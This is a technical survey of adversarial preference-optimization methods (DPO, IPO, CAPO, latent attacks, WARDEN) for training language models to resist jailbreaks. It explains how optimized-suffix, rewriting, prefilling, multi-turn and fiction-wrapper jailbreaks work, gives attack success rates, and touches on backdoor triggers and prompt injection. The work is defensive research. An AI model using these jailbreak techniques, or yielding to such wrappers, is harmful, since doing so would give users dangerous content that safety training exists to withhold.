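# Adversarial preference optimization for jailbreak robustness

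## Jailbreaks, refusal training and learning from preferences

Adversarial preference optimization is a family of methods for training language models to withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts written or optimized to make a safety-trained model answer requests it would otherwise refuse. The methods combine two older techniques. Preference optimization trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the better one labeled. Adversarial training, familiar from work on image classifiers, trains a model on inputs that currently make it fail. Researchers combined the two because refusal training, the usual safety method, teaches a model to imitate refusals of harmful requests but often fails when a request takes a form absent from the training data. The exact loss function has a large effect on whether the combination resists more kinds of attack than refusal training does, and on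 how much helpfulness the model loses.

### The request and its wrapping

A jailbreak combines a harmful request, such as one for instructions for building a weapon, with a wrapping that disguises it. The wrapping can be a fictional frame, a claimed educational purpose, an unusual language or a string of meaningless characters. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) separates the two in its notation. A seed query carries the intent, and an attacker model rewrites it into a second query that must keep that intent. If the rewrite drifts to a harmless subject, the model's answer is not evidence of whether it resists the jailbreak, so the method uses a separate judge solely to reject rewrites that have lost the original request.

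Distinguishing a harmful request from its wrapping matters for training, because a model that refuses the bare request may well answer the wrapped one. The wrapping itself is no evidence of harm. People routinely ask for fiction, translation and role-play, and a model that has learned to refuse the wrapping will refuse many legitimate requests.

*Jailbroken* (2023) gives two explanations of why jailbreak prompts work, and both are still in use. The first is "competing objectives", in which the prompt sets the model's training to be helpful against its training to be harmless. An innocent-looking instruction about the form of the reply is enough, because earlier training penalized the model for refusing harmless instructions. The second is "mismatched generalization", in which the model can answer a request but hasn't learned to refuse it, because pretraining covered far more languages, formats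 and subjects than safety training did. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls these explanations a prominent hypothesis and says that the specific reasons for failure remain poorly understood. The two explanations call for different repairs. Safety training on a wider range of prompts addresses mismatched generalization, while competing objectives require a training signal that makes the model prefer the safe answer even when the prompt pushes it to comply.

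### The supervised refusal loss

The simplest safety training is supervised fine-tuning on refusals. A developer attaches to each harmful prompt x a refusal target y⁺, a fixed safe answer, and adjusts the model to minimize

L(refusal) = −log π(y⁺ | x)

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model π gives to the whole response y. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so this is a sum of terms −log π(yₜ⁺ | x, y⁺ up to t), one for each token of the refusal. A term is small when the model would have predicted that token anyway.

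The refusal loss depends only on the probability of the refusal. Probabilities sum to one, so raising the refusal's probability lowers the total probability of all other responses, but the loss is the same whichever of them become less likely. Suppose two models can each give only three replies to a prompt: the refusal, a polite evasion and full compliance. The first model gives them probabilities of 90%, 10% and 0%, and the second gives them 90%, 0% and 10%. Both have the same refusal loss, but an attacker who asks the second model ten times can expect one harmful answer.

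The loss also has no term for prompts outside the dataset, so the model's behaviour on a wrapped version of x depends on generalization. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, observe that jailbreaks often succeed by getting the model to begin a harmful response, which it then fails to correct. The plain refusal loss trains the model only on refusals that start from the first word, so the model gets no practice at stopping halfway.

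### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. In safety training, the rejected response is usually a harmful answer. The chosen response may be a refusal or a deflection, which is a safe answer that gives the user related harmless information. Paulus and colleagues prefer deflections.

The label on a pair is only a ranking, so a learning algorithm needs some assumption that connects rankings to scores. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for analysing paired comparisons. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the chance of one response beating another depends on the difference between their rewards:

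P(y⁺ beats y⁻ | x) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 5 gives 99.3%. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the probability, and the derivation below depends on this.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this assumption in two stages. Developers first fit a reward model, a network that outputs r(x, y), by minimizing −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over a set of labelled pairs. They then train the language model to maximize

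E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here E is an average over responses sampled from the model being trained, and π₀ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting point. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) over the same responses, and it grows as the trained model moves away from the reference. The coefficient β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Without the penalty, the model can start producing texts on which the reward model was never accurate, or collapse onto one response that happens to score well. In safety training, that response could easily be a blanket refusal.

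### The derivation of DPO

The second stage of RLHF takes a lot of compute and is often unstable. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that one can skip this stage and the separate reward model by training directly on the preference pairs. The derivation of direct preference optimization (DPO) has three steps.

The first step finds the best possible model for a given reward. For a single prompt, the RLHF objective is the average of r − β log(π / π₀) over responses from π. Dividing by −β turns the problem into minimizing the average of log(π / π₀) − r / β, which equals the average of log( π / (π₀ · exp(r / β)) ). The denominator looks like a probability distribution but does not sum to one. Let Z(x) be its sum over all possible responses, and define

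πᵣ(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimize is now KL(π ‖ πᵣ) − log Z(x). Since log Z(x) does not depend on π, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π = πᵣ, the optimum is πᵣ. This is the reference model with its probabilities reweighted by reward, where each additional β of reward multiplies a response's weight by e, about 2.7.

This closed form is of little direct use, because Z(x) is a sum over every text the model could write. The second step therefore turns the equation round. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the model that is optimal for it:

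r(x, y) = β log( πᵣ(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

In the third step this expression goes into the Bradley-Terry formula, which contains only a difference of rewards. The chosen and the rejected response answer the same prompt, so both carry the same term β log Z(x), and the subtraction removes it. What remains is β times the margin m, which measures how much more the trained model favours the chosen over the rejected response than the reference model does:

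m = log( π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ) − log( π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) )

L(DPO) = −log σ( β m )

The loss is a logistic regression on the margin. Every quantity in it is a probability that the two models can compute in one pass over the text. The normalizer cancels only because the two responses share a prompt, so a method that replaces the prompt x with a jailbreak must score both responses under the jailbreak for the derivation to hold.

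The margin measures change relative to the reference model, so a model can have a large margin on a prompt and still fail it. In a made-up example, the reference model responds to a jailbreak by giving the refusal a log-probability of −20 and the harmful answer −10. After some training the values are −15 and −12. The refusal has gained 5 and the harmful answer has lost 2, so the margin is 7. With β = 0.1, the DPO loss has fallen from 0.69, its value at a margin of zero, to 0.40, but the harmful answer is still about 20 times as likely as the refusal.

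Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on sentiment control, summarization and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, and found it at least as effective as RLHF. None of those tasks involves an attacker, so evidence for DPO as a defence has to come from later work.

### IPO and its finite target

The logistic loss has a weakness when the labels for a pair of responses all agree. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, consider a response that always beats another. The Bradley-Terry probability must then equal 1, which requires an infinite difference in reward. The closed form above then gives the losing response a probability of zero whatever the value of β, so the KL penalty has no effect. This can also happen by chance in small datasets, where a response that 80% of people would prefer can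 easily win all of its two or three comparisons. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF suffers less because its reward model never fits the labels perfectly and so never reaches infinite rewards. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

Safety data are close to this extreme because people who build datasets of refusals and harmful answers almost always label the refusal as chosen.

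Identity preference optimization (IPO) is an alternative that does not assume the Bradley-Terry model. It is a special case of a general objective, which is to maximize the average of some function Ψ(p) minus the KL penalty, where p is the probability that the model's response beats one from a fixed comparison distribution. When Ψ(p) = log( p / (1 − p) ) and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the optimum is the same as for RLHF and DPO. That function goes to infinity as p approaches 1, so it can outweigh the KL penalty. IPO instead uses Ψ(p) = p, which cannot exceed 1.

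The same reweighting argument then gives a condition on the optimal model: for any two responses, the margin between them equals the difference in their average win probabilities divided by β. IPO trains towards this condition with a squared error. The data contain only wins and losses, so each pair enters twice, once as a win with a target of 1/β and once in reverse order as a loss with a target of 0. The mean of the two squared errors is, up to a constant,

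L(IPO) = ( m − 1/(2β) )²

The IPO loss pulls the margin towards a fixed finite value, which is 5 when β = 0.1 (Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues write β as τ). The model in the example above has a margin of 7, so IPO would reduce it to 5, while the DPO loss would keep falling as the margin widened. In the simplest case, the reference model considers two responses equally likely and one of them always wins. DPO then moves all probability to the winner for every β, while IPO stops at 62% for β = 1 and at 99.3% for β = 0.1.

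The experiments behind this comparison used toy problems with three or four possible "responses" and no language model. They show that DPO can ignore its reference model completely, but they don't show how close it comes to doing so in an ordinary training run, which is short and uses a network that cannot set each probability independently.

IPO also has weaknesses. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, credit its squared loss with keeping the trained model's probability ratios near those of the reference model. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that the loss controls only a ratio. Both responses in a pair could become a thousand times less likely without changing the margin, and the lost probability would go to texts that nobody has ranked.

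Another consequence of the fixed target is probably more serious for jailbreaks. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that IPO adds a constant to the reference model's existing preference, so the trained model ranks a pair correctly only if the constant is large enough to overcome the reference model's bias. In the example, the reference model favoured the harmful answer by 10 units of log-probability. A perfect IPO solution with β = 0.1 adds 5 units towards the refusal, which leaves the harmful answer about 150 times as likely. Reversing the order would take a β below 0.05. A successful jailbreak is by definition a prompt that shifts the model towards the harmful answer, so a β that works for summaries may be far too large to correct that shift.

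The original forms of DPO and IPO are offline, meaning that the preference pairs come from a fixed dataset. In an online version, the current model samples two responses, called rollouts, and a judge picks the better one. Calandriello and colleagues proposed an online version of IPO and proved that its optimum is the equilibrium of a game the model plays against itself. Online pairs are attractive for safety work because the harmful answers in an old dataset may look nothing like those the model would now give.

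### Adversarial training as a minimax problem

None of these losses contains an attacker. Adversarial training adds one by placing a search inside the training objective. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Preference Learning for Robust LLM Alignment*, take the standard formulation from work that Aleksander Mądry and colleagues published in 2017. For a model with parameters θ and a loss L it reads

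minimize over θ: E[ max over x′ in A(x) of L(θ; x′, y) ]

where A(x) is the set of changes the attacker may make to the input x, and y is the desired output. The formula works from the inside out. The inner step holds the model fixed and looks for the allowed input with the highest loss. The outer step holds that input fixed and updates the model to lower the loss on it. The update changes which input is worst, so the two steps have to alternate.

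For images, A(x) is usually a set of pixel changes too small for a person to notice. Text has no equally natural limit, because A(x) includes every way of presenting the same request, and nobody can list them all. Tokens are also discrete, so a search cannot move between prompts in small continuous steps toward a higher loss. Any practical inner search therefore finds a bad input but rarely the worst one, and the loss it finds is a lower bound on the true worst-case loss. A defender trained against a weak search can appear robust only because the search fails to find the attacks that still work.

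The formula does not specify the loss L. If L is the refusal loss, the inner step searches for the wrapping that makes refusal least likely. If L is a preference loss, it searches for the wrapping that most favours the harmful answer over the safe one. Developers can therefore train on attacks without training on preferences, or the reverse. An experiment that compares a preference loss on attacked prompts with a refusal loss on plain ones changes both, so its result cannot show which change caused any difference.

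### Attacks, test sets and measures

Experiments on these methods repeatedly use four families of attack. Optimized-suffix attacks use the target model's gradients to search for a string of tokens that makes the model more likely to comply when the string is added after the request. The best known is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). In attacker-model rewriting, used by PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) and TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), a second language model repeatedly rephrases the request based on the target's replies. Prefilling attacks supply the opening of a compliant answer for the model to continue. Multi-turn attacks spread the request over several messages, none of which has to look alarming on its own.

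The usual measure of all of them is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. It depends on the model, the attack and the judge. Wang and colleagues report that Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, gave harmful answers to 56.25% of plain requests and to 67.5% under GCG. Ordinary DPO on human judgements of harmlessness, with no attacks in the training data, lowered the rate to 32.5% on plain requests but only to 58.75% under GCG. Testing only plain requests would therefore have made the model seem much safer than it was.

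Tests also differ in when the attack prompts are made. A fixed attack uses prompts made earlier, often against other models. It is easy to run and repeat, but the defended model may have learned little more than the style of those prompts. An adaptive attack optimizes its prompts against the defended model itself, which amounts to running the inner search of the minimax problem again after training. A model can have a low attack success rate on fixed prompts and a high one under adaptive attacks, and Paulus and colleagues describe even carefully trained current models as far from robust against adaptive attacks.

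A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. Evaluations therefore also need to measure over-refusal, which is the refusal of harmless requests, especially those that resemble harmful ones.

Three public test sets supply most of the prompts. HarmBench is a collection of harmful requests with a common procedure for running attacks and judging the answers. WildJailbreak is a large synthetic dataset of plain and disguised prompts, including both harmful prompts and harmless ones written in the style of jailbreaks. XSTest measures over-refusal with safe questions that share vocabulary with dangerous ones, such as how to kill a process on a computer.

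## Putting the attack inside the preference loss

An adversarial preference objective is a preference loss computed on an attacked prompt. The preference pairs are the same as in ordinary safety training. At each training step, a search goes through the allowed changes A(x) to a harmful request x and looks for an input x′ that makes the harmful response y⁻ likely:

x′ = the member of A(x) with the highest π(y⁻ | x′)

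The update then trains the model to prefer y⁺ to y⁻ on that input:

minimize over θ: E[ ℓ(m′) ]

m′ = log( π(y⁺ | x′) / π₀(y⁺ | x₀) ) − log( π(y⁻ | x′) / π₀(y⁻ | x₀) )

Here ℓ is the DPO or IPO loss, and x₀ is the prompt given to the reference model, either the original request x or the attacked prompt x′. This choice can determine whether training reverses the model's preference for the harmful answer.

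The search looks for an input that elicits the harmful response, whereas the minimax formula maximizes the loss. Targeting the harmful response is safer for IPO, because its squared loss is high when the margin is either far below or far above its target. A search for the highest loss could therefore return an input that the model already refuses very firmly, and the update would then train the model to refuse it less firmly. DPO doesn't have this problem, because its loss always falls as the margin grows.

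### Methods with similar names

In the DPO literature, "robust" often means robust to wrong labels rather than to adversarial prompts. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) considers an attacker who swaps the chosen and rejected labels on some training pairs to steer the model towards behaviour the attacker wants. One defence removes the K pairs with the highest impact on training, and the other gives such pairs less weight. Neither changes the prompts, so the model isn't trained on jailbreaks.

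Robust Prompt Optimization puts jailbreaks inside its objective, but it trains a prompt suffix and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The method, introduced in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2024), alternates between two steps. The first selects, from a set of jailbreaks, the one that makes the harmful answer most likely. The second searches token by token for a defensive suffix that makes a refusal likely despite that jailbreak. The model's operator then adds the suffix to users' prompts. On JailbreakBench, a public set of harmful requests, the suffix lowered the attack success rate to 6% on GPT-4 and 0% on Llama-2. The loss is the ordinary refusal loss and contains no rejected response.

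At least two methods share the name "adversarial DPO". Kim and Lee (2024), in *Adversarial DPO*, try to make a chatbot less toxic. They fine-tune Llama 2 on toxic conversations marked with a control token, so that the model produces toxic replies whenever the token is present. They then use these replies as additional rejected responses, with their own penalty term. The response is adversarial, but the prompt is an ordinary conversation that no search has modified. On conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot, the method produced more toxic replies than plain DPO from the same starting model (1.2% against 0.2%) but fewer evasive ones (33.9% against 41.5%).

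The other method is for models that accept images. *Adversary-Aware DPO* (Weng, Lou and colleagues, 2025) searches for a worst-case change to the image, or to the model's internal representation of image and text, and computes the DPO loss under that change. This fits the definition above.

### Which prompt the reference model reads

The trained model receives x′. Giving x′ to the reference model as well can cause problems, as an example with invented log-probabilities shows.

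| | Refusal | Harmful answer | Refusal minus harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model on the request x | −20 | −60 | 40 |
| Reference model on the jailbreak x′ | −47 | −29 | −18 |
| Trained model on the jailbreak x′ | −45 | −30 | −15 |

The reference model firmly refuses the bare request but complies with the jailbreak. The model in training has improved a little, but on the jailbreak it still gives the harmful answer a log-probability 15 nats higher than the refusal, which makes the harmful answer about 3 million times as likely.

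The margin is the trained model's entry in the last column minus the reference's entry. With an attacked reference, the margin is −15 − (−18) = 3. At β = 0.1 this gives a DPO loss of 0.55, which is lower than the 0.69 for a model that has not changed. With a clean reference, computed on x, the margin is −15 − 40 = −55 and the loss is 5.50. The trained model's outputs are the same in both calculations, but only the clean reference gives a loss that reflects how bad they are.

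The choice of reference also affects how strongly each update corrects the model. DPO's gradient on a pair is proportional to σ(−βm), a factor between 0 and 1. In the example, the factor is 0.43 with the attacked reference and 0.996 with the clean one. If training continues until the refusal and the harmful answer are equally likely on the jailbreak, the factor falls to 0.14 with the attacked reference, where the margin is now 18, but is still 0.98 with the clean one, where the margin is −40. With an attacked reference, DPO's updates therefore lose most of their strength before the model prefers the refusal. Further training can still produce that preference, because the logistic loss has no finite target for the margin.

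IPO does have a target margin, so the reference determines the final result. At β = 0.1 the target is 5. With the attacked reference, a model that meets the target exactly has a difference of −18 + 5 = −13, so the harmful answer is still about 440,000 times as likely as the refusal. With the clean reference, the difference is 40 + 5 = 45, and the refusal is far more likely.

The DPO derivation still holds with a clean reference, even though the terms no longer all share one prompt as they do in the standard version. The normalizer cancels as long as both responses are compared with the same reference distribution, and here both use π₀(· | x). The KL penalty now measures how far the model's answers to the jailbreak have moved from the original model's answers to the bare request. The penalty is zero if the model ignores the wrapping and answers as the original model would answer the bare request.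 With an attacked reference, the penalty instead keeps the model close to the way it behaved when jailbroken.

However, a clean reference requires a much bigger change. In the example, IPO has to move the margin by 60 units with the clean reference and by 2 with the attacked one. The gradient of a squared loss is proportional to the error, so the first update is 30 times as strong with the clean reference. Changes of that size may well damage other abilities. The clean reference also depends on the original model refusing the bare request. If the model complies, as Mistral-7B-Instruct often did in tests by Wang and colleagues, π₀(· | x) favours the harmful answer too, and IPO's fixed shift may be too small to reverse that.

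APL, from Wang and colleagues, and AdvGame, from Paulus and colleagues, use attackers that write text, and the reference model in their losses reads the attacked input. The methods in the rest of this section search for attacks among vectors instead of words, and their reference models read the clean input.

### How CAPO works

Continuous adversarial preference optimization (CAPO) is a version of IPO with a clean reference. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) introduced it to avoid the computation needed to search through text.

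A language model first converts each token of the prompt into a vector called an embedding. CAPO's attack adds a small vector δᵢ to each embedding. The length of each δᵢ is at most ε, which for the models trained with CAPO is at most a tenth of the average embedding length. Changing embeddings rather than tokens lets the attack follow a gradient in small steps, but the perturbed vectors generally don't correspond to any token, so no user could type the attacked prompt.

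The inner step starts from a harmful request and the beginning of a harmful answer, and repeats one operation ten times:

δ ← δ + α · sign( ∇ log π(y⁻ | x + δ) )

The gradient shows which direction to move each coordinate of each embedding to make the harmful answer more likely. The attack moves every coordinate a fixed distance α in that direction and keeps the result within the bound. This attack is targeted because it makes one particular harmful answer more likely. An untargeted attack would only make the safe answer less likely. Xhonneux and colleagues mention combining the two, with a separate perturbation for each response, but leave this for later because of the additional computation.

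The outer step holds δ fixed and updates the model with the IPO loss, using x + δ as x′ and x as the reference model's prompt. The safe response to every request is "Sorry, I can't do that". The requests and harmful answers come from HarmBench's training data. Xhonneux and colleagues chose IPO over DPO because it is less prone to overfitting. For Gemma, a 2-billion-parameter model, they set β to 0.25, which gives a target margin of only 2. They include no harmless conversations in the training data and rely on the loss to keep the model close enough to the reference model that it doesn't refuse everything.

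They also tried an attacked reference and found that it made DPO training unstable. They hypothesize that the clean reference supplies roughly the log-probability the safe answer should have, which in the example above would be −20 instead of −47. They report no measurements of the instability, and the worked example doesn't explain it either, since it covers where training ends up, not how stable it is along the way.

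The printed formula for CAPO has a sign error that matters to anyone implementing it. It minimizes −E[ℓ(m′)], which would be correct if ℓ(m′) were log σ(βm′), because the negative of that expression is the DPO loss. But CAPO uses a squared loss, so the minus sign would push the margin as far as possible from its target. The experiments presumably minimized the squared loss itself. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) reprints the formula with the same sign.

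CAPO needs far less computation than R2D2 (robust refusal dynamic defense), an earlier method that trains a model on suffixes found by GCG. Even with a shortened search, R2D2 takes 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes to produce each adversarial example, while CAPO takes 10 of each. On a single GPU, one update of the weights took 3.2 seconds with CAPO and about 26 minutes with R2D2. A whole CAPO run used about one three-hundredth as many passes as R2D2.

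### From perturbed vectors to real jailbreaks

A defence trained against vectors that nobody can type is useful only if it also works against text attacks. Xhonneux and colleagues tested this on 40 harmful requests from HarmBench with GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN, a genetic algorithm that evolves readable jailbreak prompts. They also ran an in-context attack, which places 64 examples of compliant answers before the request. Their other method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), uses the same kind of attack with a loss that raises the probability of the refusal and lowers that of the harmful answer, without a reference model. It also adds ordinary conversations to the training data. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

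| Model | Training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | In-context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | none | 25 | 12.5 | 40 | 85 |
| Phi-3-mini | CAT | 5 | 2.5 | 40 | 0 |
| Phi-3-mini | CAPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17.5 |
| Gemma-2B | none | 70 | 12.5 | 27.5 | 42 |
| Gemma-2B | CAT | 5 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemma-2B | CAPO | 17.5 | 5 | 12.5 | 0 |

CAPO lowered every attack success rate for both models, although training had included no text jailbreaks. A further adaptive attack on Phi-3-mini succeeded on every request before CAPO training and on none afterward. The claim of "100% attack robustness" for this model is too strong, because the in-context attack still succeeded on 7 of the 40 requests.

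Zero successes in 40 attempts also leaves room for a true success rate of up to about 7%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A model that gave harmful answers to 7% of such requests would still get through 40 of them without a failure about one time in twenty. The three zeros for Phi-3-mini do not combine into zero in 120, since all three attacks used the same requests. Small differences in the table are weak evidence too, because each request is worth 2.5 percentage points.

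In an ablation, training with the preference loss but without the attack did not measurably improve robustness against GCG. When Xhonneux and colleagues used the same IPO loss without the perturbations, GCG's success rate fell by 2.5 points on Gemma and rose by 2.5 points on Phi-3-mini, a change of one request in either direction. With the perturbations, it fell by 52.5 points on Gemma and 25 points on Phi-3-mini. Negative preference optimization, a loss that only pushes the model away from rejected responses, was equally ineffective without an attack. An attack that used much less compute, with one gradient step instead of ten, still lowered GCG's success rate on Gemma by 62.5 points.

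The comparison of CAPO with CAT comes closer to testing the preference loss, because both methods attack the embeddings in the same way. CAPO did far better than CAT against PAIR on Phi-3-mini, but worse against GCG on Gemma and against the in-context attack on Phi-3-mini. The two methods also differ in the number of passes through the data, the size of the perturbation and the use of harmless conversations, so even the clear differences can't be attributed to the loss alone.

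Another weakness appeared when Xhonneux and colleagues politely rephrased HarmBench's requests, which are written as commands. On the polite versions, CAPO raised the attack success rate from 5% to 10% on Gemma but lowered it from 25% to 0% on Phi-3-mini. The researchers warn that the automatic judge sometimes classified harmful answers as safe in this test.

Researchers only partly understand why perturbing embeddings during training should help against text attacks. Xhonneux and colleagues compared versions of Gemma trained with different settings and found a correlation of 0.99 between the loss of the embedding attack and the loss of GCG, but their p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to a sample of just four models. They also confirmed that an embedding attack with no bound on its size breaks all their models. This shows that the training hasn't simply spoiled the gradients that attacks depend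 on, but also that the defence holds only near the original prompt. A jailbreak in words adds or replaces whole tokens, and its effect on the model is not guaranteed to resemble that of a small perturbation.

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) analyses linear transformers, simplified models that learn a task from examples in the prompt, and derives a bound on their error under attack. The bound shrinks as the perturbations used in training grow. The paper also uses this theory to design a new version of CAT, which balanced robustness and usefulness better than the original across six language models and six jailbreak attacks. The theory doesn't cover the preference loss or the reference model, so it supports only the parts of CAPO that it shares with CAT.

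*SecPO* (2026) reports a negative result for a related problem, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the model processes for someone else. The experiment added embedding attacks to DPO training on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each attack took five or ten steps towards the response that obeys the injected instruction, and applied the perturbation in one of three places. All six configurations had higher attack success rates (2.2% to 7.0%) than DPO without the attacks (1.8%).

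This doesn't contradict the CAPO results, because the threat is different. The baselines also differ, since the DPO baseline in *SecPO* already trained on injections written as text, while CAPO's ablation contained no attacks. Embedding attacks may therefore be a low-compute substitute for text attacks, adding little when training already includes them.

### Attacks on hidden layers and images

Latent adversarial training moves the perturbation deeper into the network. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, perturb the activations of the prompt's tokens at four layers spread through the model. They reason that later layers represent more abstract features than the embeddings do, so an attack there can act more directly on whatever produces the harmful behaviour.

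They combined this with DPO, following the minimax formula more closely than CAPO does. Their attacker minimizes the DPO loss with the labels reversed, −log σ(−βm′), which is lowest when the margin m′ is lowest. The defender's loss, −log σ(βm′), is highest at the same point. The attack therefore makes the harmful answer more likely and the safe one less likely, while CAPO's attack targets only the harmful answer. The reference model runs unperturbed. Another DPO term trains the model on pairs of helpful and unhelpful answers without the attack.

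Sheshadri and colleagues tested the combination on backdoors, not jailbreaks. A backdoor is a hidden trigger, such as a string of characters, that someone has trained a model to answer with harmful text. The defender knew what sort of behaviour to remove but not the trigger. For one of the five backdoored models, responses to triggered prompts scored an average of −10.1 on a safety reward model before training, −4.3 after plain DPO and 2.5 after DPO with latent attacks. Scores for the other four models moved in the same direction. Like a jailbreak, a trigger is an unfamiliar input that switches on harmful behaviour. But a backdoor is planted deliberately, and a defence that removes it may not work on weaknesses that arose by themselves.

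Their jailbreak experiments used a refusal loss with an additional term that lowers the probability of the harmful answer. On Llama-3-8B, adding attacks on both the embeddings and the hidden layers to training with this loss lowered PAIR's success rate from 14.3% to 3.3% and prefilling's from 13.5% to 6.8%. These results are good evidence that latent attacks are useful in training, but they don't show whether the attacks work better with a preference loss.

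Weng and colleagues change the reference model as well as the input. They work with LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about images. In the first stage, they train it on attacked inputs with a refusal loss, plus a loss on harmless examples to preserve its general ability. In the second stage, the resulting model is the frozen reference for DPO. It receives the clean input, while the model being trained receives an attacked image or has its internal representation perturbed. The first stage addresses the weakness of clean references described above. When the reference favours the refusal more strongly, the trained model must also favour it more strongly to reach the same margin.

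Weng and colleagues report that the full method had the lowest attack success rate against almost all the attacks they tried on two versions of LLaVA. The hardest of these attacks use gradients to optimize an image's pixels, as does one version of the training attack. This makes the test easier in one respect than CAPO's, where robustness to continuous changes has to carry over to attacks made of words.

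### Giving the hardest examples more weight

CAPO averages its loss over all training examples, so a few requests on which the attack works very well can disappear among many on which it fails. Zhang and colleagues replace the average with a worst case. Their method, WARDEN, considers every reweighting of the training examples within a fixed KL divergence d of equal weights, and minimizes the loss under the least favourable one. This sounds like another expensive search, but it has a closed form:

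minimize λd + (λ + κ) · log( mean of exp( L / (λ + κ) ) )

In effect, each example receives a weight proportional to exp( L / (λ + κ) ), where L is the example's CAPO loss, λ controls how uneven the weights become, and κ is a constant that keeps the calculation stable. If two examples have losses of 1 and 3, they receive 45% and 55% of the weight when λ + κ = 10, which is close to an ordinary average, and 12% and 88% when λ + κ = 1. The best-performing version recalculates λ at every training step.

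For a baseline, Zhang and colleagues retrained CAT and CAPO from the public code. The next table shows attack success rates in percent, averaged over plain requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG. The second column gives the rate for plain requests alone, before any of this training.

| Model | Plain requests, original model | Original model | CAT | CAPO | CAPO with WARDEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
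| Zephyr-7B | 82.5 | 85.6 | 7.5 | 22.6 | 12.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 80 | 85 | 10 | 44.1 | 20.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | 2.5 | 11.3 | 10.6 | 0 | 0.1 |

These results are much less favourable to CAPO than the original ones. In the new experiments, CAPO was better than CAT on Llama-2 but clearly worse on Zephyr and Mistral, where even the reweighted version did worse than plain CAT. Xhonneux and colleagues' results table labels a Zephyr model with rates of 10% or less as CAPO, but the label is probably a mistake, because they attribute the model's PAIR result to CAT in the text and list CAPO's training settings only for Phi-3-mini and Gemma.

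The clean reference is a possible explanation. Before training, Llama-2 refused nearly all plain requests, so its reference strongly favoured refusal. Zephyr and Mistral answered about four in five, and IPO could shift their preference by only a fixed amount, which is 2 units at the β of 0.25 used for Gemma. CAT has no reference model to limit it in this way. After CAPO, Mistral still gave harmful answers to 67.5% of plain requests with no attack, as one would expect if the reference were the obstacle. The three models differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't settle whether the reference is the cause. Nobody has yet published the obvious test, repeating the Mistral run with a smaller β or with a reference that has first learned to refuse.

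WARDEN's gains depend heavily on how λ is chosen. With λ fixed at 5, the average attack success rate on Mistral was 53.6%, higher than for CAPO with no reweighting, and learning λ gradually during training lowered it only to 36–39%. On Zephyr, WARDEN improved robustness, but the share of simple harmless questions the model answered fell from 97.5% to 47.5%, so some of the added safety may be just a greater tendency to refuse.

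## Preference pairs built from successful jailbreaks

CAPO and similar methods search for an attack at every training step. A developer can instead run text jailbreaks against the model beforehand, collect its harmful answers and store them in ordinary preference pairs. Training then needs only a standard DPO run, and the attacks are prompts that a user could type. The results depend heavily on how the developer builds the pairs.

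### From a request to a pair

Suppose the seed request asks for instructions for a harmful task T. The attack rewrites it as a request for a scene from a novel in which a retired expert teaches an apprentice to do T and explains every step. The developer samples several responses to this attacked prompt from the model, and a judge checks each one for usable instructions. If a response contains them, it becomes the rejected side of a preference pair. The chosen side is a safe answer to the same attacked prompt, such as a scene in which the expert talks about regretting the work and gives no technical detail.

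Both the preferred and the rejected answer should be paired with the prompt that contains the jailbreak. If they are paired with the bare request instead, the model is trained on a prompt it may already refuse, rather than the one that jailbroke it.

From this pair alone, the model could learn either to withhold instructions for T or to keep technical detail out of fiction. The developer therefore adds a benign lookalike, a prompt with the same wrapper but a harmless task in place of T, such as repairing a clock. For this prompt, the full scene is the chosen answer and a refusal is the rejected one. Because both pairs use the same wrapper, the model can only tell which answer to prefer from the task.

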